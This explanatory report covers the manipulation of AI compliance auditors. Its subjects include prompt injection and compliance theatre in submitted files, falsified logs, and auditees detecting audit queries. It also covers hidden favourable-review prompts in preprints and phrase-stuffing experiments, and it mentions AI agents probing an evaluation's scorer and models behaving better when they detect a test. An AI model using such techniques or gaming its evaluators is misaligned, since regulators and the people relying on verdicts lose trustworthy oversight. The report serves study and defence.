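# Protecting AI compliance auditors from manipulation: defences and how well they hold

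## What an AI compliance auditor does and how its verdict can be corrupted

An AI compliance auditor is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that examines evidence about a product or an organisation and issues a verdict on whether it complies with a law or a policy. The company or AI system under examination is the auditee. Regulators, consultants and in-house audit teams do this work by hand today, and it is expensive. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test files for AI auditors, cites estimates of up to two and a half days and 7,500 euros for each AI system assessed under the European Union's AI Act. An automated auditor could be far cheaper, but the auditee wants a particular verdict and usually supplies most of what the auditor reads.

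As of late 2026, the role of AI auditors in law is still mostly prospective. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) proposes legal credit for firms that properly use approved AI compliance tools, but only two of the twelve public AI Act checkers surveyed in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) use AI. Much of the demand for AI auditors would come from the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which the European Union postponed in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the stand-alone uses, but gives the old date of 2 August 2026.

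### A credit scorer under audit

Halden Credit is an invented firm that runs a scoring service for banks. Its statistical model takes forty facts about a loan applicant and returns a probability of default. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so Halden will have to show, among other things, that it manages risks, governs its data, keeps records, provides human oversight and reaches adequate accuracy. The service has two defects. The employees who should review every refusal approve each one in about four seconds, and the model rejects far too many creditworthy applicants under 25.

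Halden uploads eighty pages of technical documentation, a table of test results, a month of review logs and a key to an interface for scoring made-up applicants. The auditor's software splits the documentation into passages and matches them to the relevant legal requirements. It also sends a few hundred made-up applicants to the scoring model and records the results. A language model then receives one requirement at a time, with the matching passages and records, and returns "compliant" or "not compliant" with reasons. Under a fixed rule, the firm fails if it fails any requirement. If the evidence is true and the language model reads it competently, Halden fails on oversight and accuracy.

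Who runs the auditor matters. The amended Act lists the types of system for which outside certification bodies can seek designation. The only stand-alone high-risk uses on that list are biometric and emotion-recognition systems, so it leaves out credit scoring. A regulator or a bank that buys the scores may therefore run Halden's auditor, but Halden itself or a consultant it pays may just as well run it.

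### One stream of text

The component that reaches the verdict is a model judge, a language model prompted or trained to score or classify material against stated criteria. As a function it looks like this:

$$V = J_\theta(M, K, I)$$

Here $M$ is the material (Halden's documentation, tables and logs), $K$ the criteria (the text of an article and what counts as meeting it), $I$ the instructions (the task and the form of the answer), $\theta$ the model's learned parameters and $V$ the verdict with its reasons. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, uses nearly the same definition but combines criteria and instructions into "context".

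In principle, the auditor takes instructions, criteria and material as three separate inputs, but software joins them end to end into a single input for the model. The model then produces the verdict one piece of text at a time, computing probabilities for what comes next.

To see why the join matters, follow a word through the model. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, a vector, from one shared table, so "must" gets the same starting vector in Article 14 of the Act as in a sentence by Halden's lawyers. Then, layer after layer, each position in the text takes in a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write the mix at a position that feeds the decision as a sum of two parts:

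$$\tilde h = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_j W h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_j W h_j$$

$T$ is the set of trusted positions (instructions and criteria), $U$ is the set of untrusted positions (Halden's material), $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $\alpha_j$ is the weight it receives, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The vectors from trusted and untrusted positions go through the same arithmetic and are added into the same total.

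Developers mark the parts of a model's input with delimiters and role labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such marks useful practice but adds that they "do not create a hard security boundary". Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer a reason in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They built probes that measure which role a model internally assigns to a stretch of text, and found that the assignment follows how the text sounds rather than its label. Planted text that imitates a trusted role occupies the same internal region as text that really has that role. The degree of confusion, measured before the model produces any output, predicts whether an attack will succeed.

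This design is open to prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the material under review as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with the older SQL injection attack in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, someone enters a database command where a program expects ordinary data. Engineers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He prefers to treat the model as a confusable deputy, a component that an attacker can trick into using powers the attacker lacks. The auditor, for example, can issue a pass, which Halden cannot issue for itself. He advises reducing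 the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, and reconsidering the use of a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Pant and colleagues go further and offer a proof that no defence inside a model of this kind can guarantee perfect prevention. One step concerns how well anything could tell trusted from untrusted text by inspecting the vectors alone. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible guesser errs at the rate

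$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors) to 1 (the distributions never overlap). At a TV of 0.98 the guesser is wrong once in a hundred, and an attacker is free to go looking for the hundredth text. For the starting vectors, overlap follows from the shared vocabulary. For the deeper vectors, where the decision takes shape, Pant and colleagues assume it and point to published attacks as support. So this is an argument against guarantees, from a preprint by independent researchers, and it gives no rate at which injections work.

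The proof also does not apply to designs that enforce a separation between trusted and untrusted text, for example with a separate encoder for each. Putting all the text in a single stream is a design choice. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes two small models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, that received system text, user text and their own answers in separate streams. With no dedicated security training, they resisted injection better than single-stream versions trained on the same data.

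An auditor probably gains less from separation than most applications would. An email assistant can forbid incoming mail from triggering any action, but an auditor has to base its verdict on the auditee's file. Separation also doesn't protect against a file that contains no instructions, only a false account of what Halden's reviewers do.

### Four points of entry

Someone can interfere with an audit through the text the auditee submits, the facts and logs behind that text, the tested system's behaviour during the audit, or the auditor's own prompt, model and software.

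The submitted text is the easiest of these to tamper with. Marino and colleagues cite earlier research in which compliance assessors called technical documentation "the most important factor" in their judgement, and they warn that developers could "game" a model judge through it. Halden could plant an injection in the text. It could also use compliance theatre, which is wording that sounds compliant but describes no change in what the firm does. For example, it could write several pages about oversight without mentioning the four seconds. Outsiders can also influence the text through anything that ends up in the file or that the auditor fetches, such as a customer complaint, a data supplier's manual or a web page, and some of them may want Halden to fail. If the audited system is a language model that drafts its own documentation, it is another author that may have a stake in the verdict.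 The defences here all apply to how the text is read and judged. They include filters for suspect passages, separation of content from instructions, retraining of the judge, and panels, in which a fixed rule combines the verdicts of several model judges.

None of that helps if the records are false. Halden could change four seconds to four minutes in its review log, or compute its accuracy table only on applicants over 30, and the documentation would then report bad figures in plain language. The auditee has the best access to the records, but the supplier of its logging software has some, as would an audited AI agent with permission to write to its own logs. The defence is to check evidence at its source, through inspections, penalties for false statements, and attestation. An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement, rooted in hardware, of which program ran on which data. O'Keefe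 and Frazier's proposal covers both routes described so far, denying legal credit to firms that give a compliance tool incomplete or misleading information and to firms that knowingly manipulate it.

Even if the documentation and logs are honest, Halden could still corrupt the verdict when the auditor tests the scoring model directly. It could recognise the auditor's queries by their account or their unnatural regularity, and route them to a model that treats applicants under 25 fairly. Or it could pass the audit with the fairer model and restore the old one a week later. A supplier that hosts the model could do either without Halden's knowledge. Halden's scorer is too simple to do any of this by itself, but a language model might detect signs of a test and behave better for as long as they last. An auditor can make its queries look like ordinary traffic, send them at unpredictable times,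 and ask for attestation that the tested program is the one that serves the banks. A theoretical defence is the manipulation-proof audit, whose estimate stays within a stated error even if the auditee later changes its system, as long as the changed system is consistent with the answers already given.

Anyone who can edit the auditor's criteria can turn a fail into a pass without touching Halden's file. Halden can do this if it runs the auditor on its own computers. It can also run an unaltered auditor several times, or on several products, and keep only the most favourable report. The auditor's supplier has the same access and may have a commercial motive to use it, since a lenient tool may sell better. An outsider would have to break in or get altered code into a component that the supplier uses. An audited AI agent could reach the auditor's prompt if the two share a machine. The remedies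 are restricted access to the auditor, an attested record of which model and prompt produced the verdict, a duty to disclose every run, and a repeat of the audit by someone the auditee does not pay.

### Error, leniency and manipulation

A wrong verdict does not prove that anyone interfered. Auditors also make ordinary errors, both too lenient and too strict, often because the case is hard. Marino and colleagues asked three legal experts to rate each file from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), and one credit-scoring file received a 1 and two 5s. When experts disagree this much, it is hard to say which verdict would be right.

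An auditor is lenient when its errors tend to favour passing. In the same test, o3 mini, an older OpenAI model, scored 54.2% of the files above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it, although nobody had manipulated the files to win a pass. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were slightly stricter than the experts, so only some AI auditors are lenient.

Manipulation requires someone who chooses the input for its effect on the verdict. A fairly clean test for manipulation through the submitted text is to change only the wording, keep the facts of the case fixed, and see whether the verdict changes. Leniency and ordinary error both make manipulation easier, because a lenient judge is easier to sway and anyone who can try repeatedly can exploit the errors. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of the possible drafts of a non-compliant file. If its errors are independent across drafts, a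 firm that tries twenty of them on its own copy of the judge finds at least one that passes with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Drafts of one file share their faults, so the real figure is probably lower, but it will still be well above 5% unless the drafts are near copies.

Researchers need separate measures of an auditor's errors and of how often manipulation succeeds. A false pass is a verdict of "compliant" on a non-compliant case, and a false fail is a verdict of "not compliant" on a compliant one. The attack success rate is the share of manipulation attempts that produce the verdict the attacker wanted. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 audited firms, 200 of which do not comply.

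| Which non-compliant firms manipulate | False passes (of 200) | False fails (of 800) | Accuracy over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (5%) | 24 (3%) | 96.6% |
| All 200, without knowing the defence | 40 (20%) | 24 (3%) | 93.6% |
| All 200, as adaptive attackers | 140 (70%) | 24 (3%) | 83.6% |
| Only 20, as adaptive attackers | 23 (11.5%) | 24 (3%) | 95.3% |

The attack success rate is 20% in the second row and 70% in the third and fourth. About 5% of the files would have passed anyway, so an experiment should report the pass rate without manipulation alongside the rate under attack. The last row is the worrying one because 14 of the 20 cheats get through, yet overall accuracy falls by only 1.3 points, which a regulator could easily mistake for noise. A bank that relies on the passes would also care about the share of passes that firms did not deserve. That share is 1.3% (10 of 786)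 with no manipulation and 15% (140 of 916) when all 200 firms attack adaptively.

High accuracy on honest files doesn't show how well a judge resists manipulation, because it is an average over files as honest firms write them. Let $x$ be the honest file for a non-compliant case and $A(x)$ the set of all files that an attacker could submit about the same case, including $x$. The honest false-pass rate is the probability that the judge passes $x$. The worst-case rate is the probability that it passes at least one member of $A(x)$. The worst-case rate is never lower than the honest rate, and it can reach 100% even when the honest rate is zero, because a judge could be right about every honest file and wrong about some rewrite of each. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the defence to search $A(x)$, and so gets closer to the worst case than one who guesses. Ye and colleagues measured a similar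 gap in frontier models, where an attack built on role confusion succeeded 60% of the time, compared with near-zero baselines. Their experiment tested general vulnerability to injected text, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often an attack would corrupt a compliance verdict.

The difference already matters for drafting laws. O'Keefe and Frazier sketch a clause under which a rule on exporting AI models would take effect only once an automated system can determine which models the rule covers, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each. They write that compliance tools should ideally withstand manipulation, but the sample clause doesn't specify whether the error rates must be measured on honest or manipulated files. A system could meet both limits on honest submissions and still clear most developers who try to evade the rule. A limit on the success rate of adaptive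 attackers would help.

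## What has been observed in tools already in use

### Twelve public compliance checkers

To find the AI Act checkers that companies are likely to come across, Tao and colleagues searched Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store of customised ChatGPT assistants, as a software developer in need of help might. They inspected the 45 tools they found in September 2025 and kept twelve. They dropped the rest because the public could not reach them, or because they offered only information or marketing, had too few users, or relied on an early draft of the Act. The European Commission runs one of the twelve, and another, from a non-profit, drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

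Of the ten checkers that don't use AI, eight are questionnaires that turn the user's answers into a report by fixed rules. The other two analyse technical material: one maps a model's benchmark results to the Act, and the other compares documentation with a checklist. The two checkers that use AI are chat assistants, but one mostly follows a script. Only the other, a customised version of ChatGPT, uses a language model to reason freely about the case. The study is therefore better evidence on how far checkers rely on their users' honesty than on how well language models resist pressure.

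To test the questionnaires, the researchers wrote fact sheets on six invented cases: emotion recognition in a workplace (which the Act prohibits), CV screening (high-risk), a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model offered to other developers, a spam filter, and a model built only for research. They used each fact sheet to answer all eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. The answers followed the fact sheets, so the reports show what an honest user gets. Even these reports were fairly vague. In the average report, 65% of the sentences contained a hedge such as "may". The six questionnaires that choose the next question from earlier answers also don't assess the high-risk duties in Articles 9 to 15, such as human oversight. Halden, the invented credit-scoring firm, could learn from one of them that its service is high-risk, but not whether four seconds per refusal counts as oversight.

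Tao and colleagues saw no explicit sanity check on user input in any of the twelve tools, the finding most relevant to manipulation. Halden could describe its scorer as general customer analytics and probably get a lower risk class, without planting an injection or knowing anything about language models. One questionnaire even steers honest users towards a false answer. If a user selects real-time biometric identification, the tool immediately classifies the system as prohibited, although the Act's ban concerns law enforcement. A private firm that wants to continue effectively has to tick "none of the practices mentioned". Anyone who read the answers later could not tell this workaround from an attempt to evade a valid question.

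The customised ChatGPT assistant gave unstable verdicts. Under an identical prompt, it wrongly called a system prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly called it high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it first wrongly answered "prohibited", then switched to "high-risk" after the user objected. Tao and colleagues treat this switch as user-pleasing behaviour, but the objection moved the verdict in the right direction, so the example isn't a false pass. A fair test would also object to correct verdicts and count how often the assistant changed them. These two examples, from models now more than a year old, don't establish how often verdicts change, but they do show that a firm running its own auditor could look for a favourable verdict by switching models.

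Tao and colleagues describe strategic use as a threat to this whole class of tools. A user can omit facts, choose ambiguous descriptions, or keep talking to a chat assistant until the answer improves, and the tool may then classify a high-risk system as low-risk, with no further obligations. They also say that polished compliance documents are becoming easier to produce, which may make deliberate inaccuracies harder for a later outside auditor to spot. They present no case of a real company doing any of this. The motive is also weaker than in a real audit, because these tools mostly advise the person using them. A firm that deceives its own adviser gains little unless a customer, an investor or a regulator relies on the result. O'Keefe and Frazier propose legal credit for using an approved tool, which would give firms more reason to deceive it.

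The study ends by recommending that checkers test whether answers are complete and consistent, and warn the user when there are not enough facts for an assessment. They should also record the facts entered, the assumptions, the path to the verdict and the output in a form that the user can export. Users should be able to replay an assessment when the facts or the law change. Tao and colleagues did not build or test any of these remedies.

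These measures would only partly protect against a firm that wants to cheat. A consistency check would catch Halden if it wrote in one answer that it scores loan applicants and in another that its system has no effect on individuals, but the check would miss a coherent lie. Replay would expose a verdict that depends on the choice of model or on the user's persistence. The recorded path is useful against repeated attempts only if someone other than Halden keeps it, because otherwise the firm can export its twentieth attempt and delete the other nineteen. Transparency also conflicts somewhat with preventing manipulation, since a tool that shows users its decision path lets dishonest ones see where each answer leads.

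### Hidden instructions in research manuscripts

The best-documented case of submitters addressing an AI assessor comes from academic publishing. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints (manuscripts posted online before formal peer review) contained instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The formatting hid the text from human readers, but a language model given the file could still read it. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science.

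Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, repeated the search on 7 July 2025 and found 18 papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three had more detailed instructions, which listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the journal *Nature* independently found 18 such preprints, whose authors claimed affiliation with 44 institutions in 11 countries. Nikkei counted only lead authors, which probably explains much of the difference in the number of institutions.

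The searchers probably missed a substantial share of cases, even though all three counts came to 17 or 18. Lin searched for specific phrases, which finds only wording the searcher can guess. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which Lin reads as a sign that authors copied them from one another, so a researcher who wrote a new one could easily have escaped detection. Authors could also have put an instruction in the version they sent for review and removed it before posting the paper publicly. Conference submission systems are closed to outsiders, so the 18 include only cases where the text remained in a public copy. Lin calls the number a lower bound. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers or, through Google Scholar, in published papers. This could mean that the practice is confined to computer science, or that most people remove the instructions before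 making their papers public.

It is not known whether the instructions won anyone a better review. Academica's *Researchers embedded AI prompts in preprints to secure favourable reviews* relays *Nature*'s caution that nobody knows how often AI reviewers follow such instructions. In Lin's informal test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. Controlled experiments, covered in the next section, have measured large effects from manipulated submissions in some settings.

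A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, told Nikkei Asia that inserting the prompt was inappropriate and that the team would withdraw its paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because every prompt Lin found favoured the paper's author. A real trap would expose reviewers who use AI without benefiting the author, for example by instructing the AI to review a completely different paper.

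In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML's organisers likewise called it scientific misconduct to submit a hidden prompt intended to obtain a favourable review, even though the conference forbade its reviewers to write reviews with language models. They compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept bribes. They allowed hidden prompts meant to detect AI use. A compliance regime could borrow this rule fairly directly, because the rule punishes the attempt and doesn't require proof that the planted text changed a verdict.

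Publishers had no common position on AI in peer review. Nikkei Asia noted that Elsevier banned AI tools while Springer Nature allowed them in parts of the process. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% prohibited AI use in peer review, 32% permitted it under conditions and 22% gave no guidance. These rules apply to reviewers and do little to stop authors from hiding prompts in their manuscripts. Lin wants submission sites to screen manuscripts for hidden text (a later section covers how well such detectors work) and institutions to set clear penalties. At least one major conference may already screen submissions. Philosophy News quotes an author who says that a conference rejected a paper over a hidden prompt before review began. Gibney (2025), in *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review*, reported that preprint servers were to withdraw some of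 the affected preprints.

Conference organisers have since used the same technique on reviewers. According to The Transmitter, the organisers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, put hidden prompts into papers to catch AI-written reviews, and Nihar Shah led a similar effort at ICML 2026 that covered every submission. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers with papers of their own at the conference had broken its rules on language models. If the prompts exposed any of those reviewers, language models in everyday use were following text hidden in a manuscript. The prompts' success rate is still unknown, because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI and went unnoticed.

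The authors in 2025 could not be sure that a reviewer would break the rules and use AI, whereas Halden would know that a language model was going to read its file in a compliance audit, and it could have much more at stake commercially than the acceptance of one paper. But a firm that plants an instruction leaves evidence of intent in a document it has submitted to an auditor, which its lawyers would presumably want to avoid. A careful firm would more likely choose compliance theatre, which contains no instruction to find.

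### Why so few known cases prove little

No public report confirms that a company has manipulated an AI compliance auditor. The nearest public case seems to come from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which reported the first time it had seen someone plant web content to evade an AI-based review of advertisements. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

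The lack of company cases may simply reflect how few AI auditors there are to manipulate. Even if there were many more, a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that manipulation was rare, because a successful manipulation looks exactly like a pass. A failed attempt also attracts little notice, because it produces a correct "not compliant" verdict and nobody has reason to look further. Journalists could search the preprints because they were public, but compliance files are usually confidential, and neither the auditee nor the auditor's supplier gains from publicising a corrupted verdict. If someone finds a misleading passage, the firm can call it clumsy drafting and the supplier can call the verdict an ordinary error.

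A small calculation shows how much depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose firms have manipulated $m$ audits and each manipulation has an independent probability $d$ of becoming public. The chance that no case is known is

$$P(\text{no known case}) = (1-d)^m$$

With 25 manipulated audits and a 2% chance of exposure for each, the probability of hearing of no cases is $0.98^{25}$, or about 60%. Someone who initially thought 25 such audits and none were equally likely should still put the probability of 25 at about 38% after hearing of no cases. If the chance of exposure were 20%, the probability of hearing of no cases would be only about 0.4%, so hearing of none would nearly rule out 25 manipulated audits. Both values of $d$ are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real one for compliance files. It can't be estimated from the manuscript cases because the number of authors who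 hid instructions without being caught is unknown.

A regulator could learn more by re-examining a random sample of passes than by waiting for scandals. If 1% of passes were undeserved, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them only about 5% of the time, so finding none would be decent evidence that the true rate is below 1%. Reviewers would need to be able to recognise an undeserved pass, and they would need the original submission and verdict. But some of the checkers that Tao and colleagues examined show their result on screen with no way to export it.

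## Experiments on how far manipulated documents shift compliance verdicts

### How well judges do on honest files

For AI Act documentation, the main evidence on unmanipulated files comes from AIReg-Bench, a test set by Marino and colleagues. It contains 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, covering eight uses from exam proctoring to credit scoring. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles of the Act. To write them, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini invented a system, decided whether and how it should breach the article, and then drafted the documentation. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Three legal experts from a team of six rated each excerpt for compliance and plausibility, and the median plausibility score was 4 out of 5.

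Ten language models then scored the same excerpts. Marino and colleagues compared each model with the median expert by a weighted kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of excerpts to which the experts gave score $i$ and the model gave score $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. The agreement statistic is 1 when the scores are identical and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. It ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts.

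The experts agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.651 on a similar scale called Krippendorff's alpha. Two annotators with opposite leanings account for much of the disagreement, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them. Gemini's higher score doesn't mean it assesses better than the experts, because the two statistics differ and taking the median of three people smooths out individual quirks.

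Several models were lenient, with o3 mini scoring excerpts on average 0.742 points above the median expert and GPT-4o 0.458 points above, even though the prompt already tried to discourage flattery and easy agreement. Marino and colleagues then tried a very simple defence, asking GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical". The bias shrank, but the other three measures (kappa, rank correlation and average error) all got worse. The fall in rank correlation is the most worrying, because it means the prompt probably made GPT-4o somewhat worse at telling good files from bad ones. Taking half a point off every score would have left the files in the same order, apart from ties at the bottom of the scale. The test used only honest files, and it's not known whether a harsh judge is any harder to manipulate.

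All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well agree better with experts. Results from later tests on related tasks are mixed. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CompliBench*, had judges check 318 customer-service conversations against company guidelines. GPT-5 flagged 78% to 84% of the violations, depending on the industry, but judged every turn correctly in only 28% to 47% of conversations. The researchers made the violations hard to catch by searching for ones that another AI judge had missed. Specialist products may not help much either. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the AI Act to five purpose-built assistants and three off-the-shelf ones, and concluded that specialist development alone doesn't guarantee better performance.

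*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a test in which a model judge graded three model-written judgments for a Polish professional exam. Nobody had tampered with the texts to win a pass. The judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave the judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

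### Compliant-sounding phrases in financial promotions

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) reports the most direct test of compliance theatre so far. It measures judges' accuracy, resistance to paraphrase, resistance to manipulation, and calibration (whether a stated 90% really means nine times in ten). The judges checked 168 invented cryptoasset promotions against one of two standards from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority: COBS 4.5A.3R, which requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", or the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to "deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The main judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss:120b, received the standard, a list of example phrases that count for or against compliance, and the promotion.

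Of the 168 promotions, 100 were honest, 30 were paraphrases and 10 were borderline. The remaining 28 were stuffed, meaning a language model had added at least three example phrases that pointed away from the correct verdict without changing the substance. On the Consumer Duty, the judge's accuracy was 0.74 on honest promotions and 0.27 on stuffed ones. On COBS, it was 0.96 and 0.92 respectively.

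The samples are small. The honest Consumer Duty figure has a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.87. The stuffed figures are consistent with 4 correct out of 15 for the Duty and 12 out of 13 for COBS, which add up to the 28. Those counts give 95% Wilson intervals of roughly 11% to 52% for the Duty and 67% to 99% for COBS. The difference between the two standards is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

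The drop from 0.74 to 0.27 probably also overstates what the stuffing did, because the honest promotions include compliant ones, which the judge got right. Sarkar also reports an F1 score of 0.80 on the honest Duty promotions. F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts correct passes, $FP$ false passes and $FN$ false fails (taking "compliant" as the positive class). With 20 compliant and 20 non-compliant promotions, 20 correct passes, 10 false passes and no false fails give an F1 of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.75, almost exactly the published pair. If that reconstruction is right, the judge was already passing about half of the non-compliant promotions before anyone stuffed them, and the stuffing raised the figure to about three quarters. That would be a bad judge made worse, rather than a good judge that collapsed.

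It is also unclear which verdicts should count as errors. The phrases inserted in the Duty promotions were short factual claims, for instance about the customer's finances, and a promotion would be closer to compliance if such a claim were true. Sarkar treated the rest of the promotion as decisive when labelling, which seems reasonable, but Sarkar assigned all the labels alone and no outside expert checked them. It would be useful to know how often a human reviewer given only the stuffed text would also pass it.

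Calibration did nothing to expose the problem. Sarkar converted the judge's raw score $\hat s$ into a probability of compliance with a standard correction, Platt scaling:

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\hat s+b)}}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ came from 20 honest promotions. On the other honest promotions, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of compliant cases fell from 0.22–0.27 to 0.04–0.10. But the formula takes only the score as input, so it gives honest and manipulated promotions with the same score the same probability. Suppose 100 honest promotions get a calibrated 0.9 and 90 of them comply, and then 60 stuffed, non-compliant promotions with the same raw score are added. The calibrated probability is still 0.9 for each promotion, but only 90 of the 160, or 56%, comply. To correct for this, a regulator would have to include manipulated files in the calibration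 and know how common they are.

Three simpler methods beat the model judge on the stuffed Duty promotions, with an accuracy of 0.67, though random guessing would also get 10 or more of the 15 right about 15% of the time. The three methods were sentence embedders, programs that turn a text into a vector, and Sarkar compared each promotion's vector with the vectors of the good and bad example phrases. On honest promotions all three scored 0.50, the same as chance. They resisted the inserted phrases because they couldn't detect evidence in any of the text, which makes this kind of robustness useless to an auditor.

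Sarkar also tested a cascade, in which a cheap keyword counter decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the model judge. On honest promotions, the cascade was nearly as accurate as the judge. On stuffed COBS promotions it got every one wrong, because the keyword counter treated them all as clear cases and passed none to the judge, which alone would have been right 92% of the time. Firms that want to save money will be tempted to build auditors this way, but doing so lets the most easily fooled component decide which promotions the judge reviews.

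Because gpt-oss:120b had also written the promotions, Sarkar ran a second judge from another developer, kimi-k2.6. Agreement between the two judges had a kappa of 0.49 on honest Duty promotions and 0.16, close to chance, on stuffed ones. Sarkar concludes that the weakness lies in the model and not in the test material. The drop in agreement suggests that susceptibility varies between models, but it can't show that the second judge was right. Kappa also tends towards zero when one judge gives nearly every file the same verdict.

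### Are specific rules harder to game than vague ones?

Sarkar attributes the difference between the two standards to the example phrases. Those for the Duty were factual claims that look like evidence, while those for COBS were general statements of quality, which prove nothing by themselves. The results don't clearly show that specific rules protect an auditor and vague ones don't, because the COBS standard, "fair, clear and not misleading", is narrower than the Duty's "good outcomes" but hardly specific.

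Another difference, which may matter more, is whether the judge can apply the rule from the text alone. A judge can tell whether a promotion is clear by reading it, but whether customers get good outcomes depends on their finances, the fees and the aftercare, which the text can only report. When a rule concerns facts outside the file, a bare assertion supplies the missing information, and the judge has no way to check it. Much of the AI Act concerns facts of this kind. Halden's auditor can tell from the documentation whether it describes an oversight procedure, but not whether the reviewers really review anything. If so, access to the review logs would help the auditor more than sharper wording would (a later section covers checking claims against records).

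Experiments on compliance paperwork had similar results. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five language models produce industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and customs forms, from invented source files, and planted manipulations in 3,000 trials. Manipulations that substituted false information succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the type of document. Those that told the model to override its instructions succeeded in 47.7% overall. The most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, never followed an override but reproduced false information 45% of the time. The study did not test compliance verdicts, and half the manipulations were in the prompt, which an auditee would not normally have access to. Still, newer models seem to be improving much more at ignoring planted instructions than at detecting false information.

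Wording can shift a verdict even when an explicit rule covers the case. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on a tabletop game whose rulebook is fairly clear about which risky actions require a dice roll. The models ruled on players' descriptions of their actions, and experienced players had checked the correct answers. Across plain and slanted descriptions together, the models waived an average of 9.26% of mandatory rolls. GPT-5.4 got 8% of cases wrong when the player described the action plainly and 43% when the player added a plausible but irrelevant argument for why it would succeed. The GPT models almost never demanded an unnecessary roll, so nearly all their errors favoured the player.

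The game results also include models from 2026, and newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 had a higher overall failure rate (18.2%) than the older GPT-5 (14.3%). GPT-5.5 had a lower rate (7.2%), but still failed more often than the small GPT-5-mini from August 2025 (5.3%). Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, failed 3.1% of the time. The game is very different from an audit, but it isolates the effect of wording better than Sarkar's test does, because the action and the correct answer stay fixed. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested the same idea earlier and found that persuasive language raised the scores every judge model gave to flawed solutions, even though the solutions' content had not changed.

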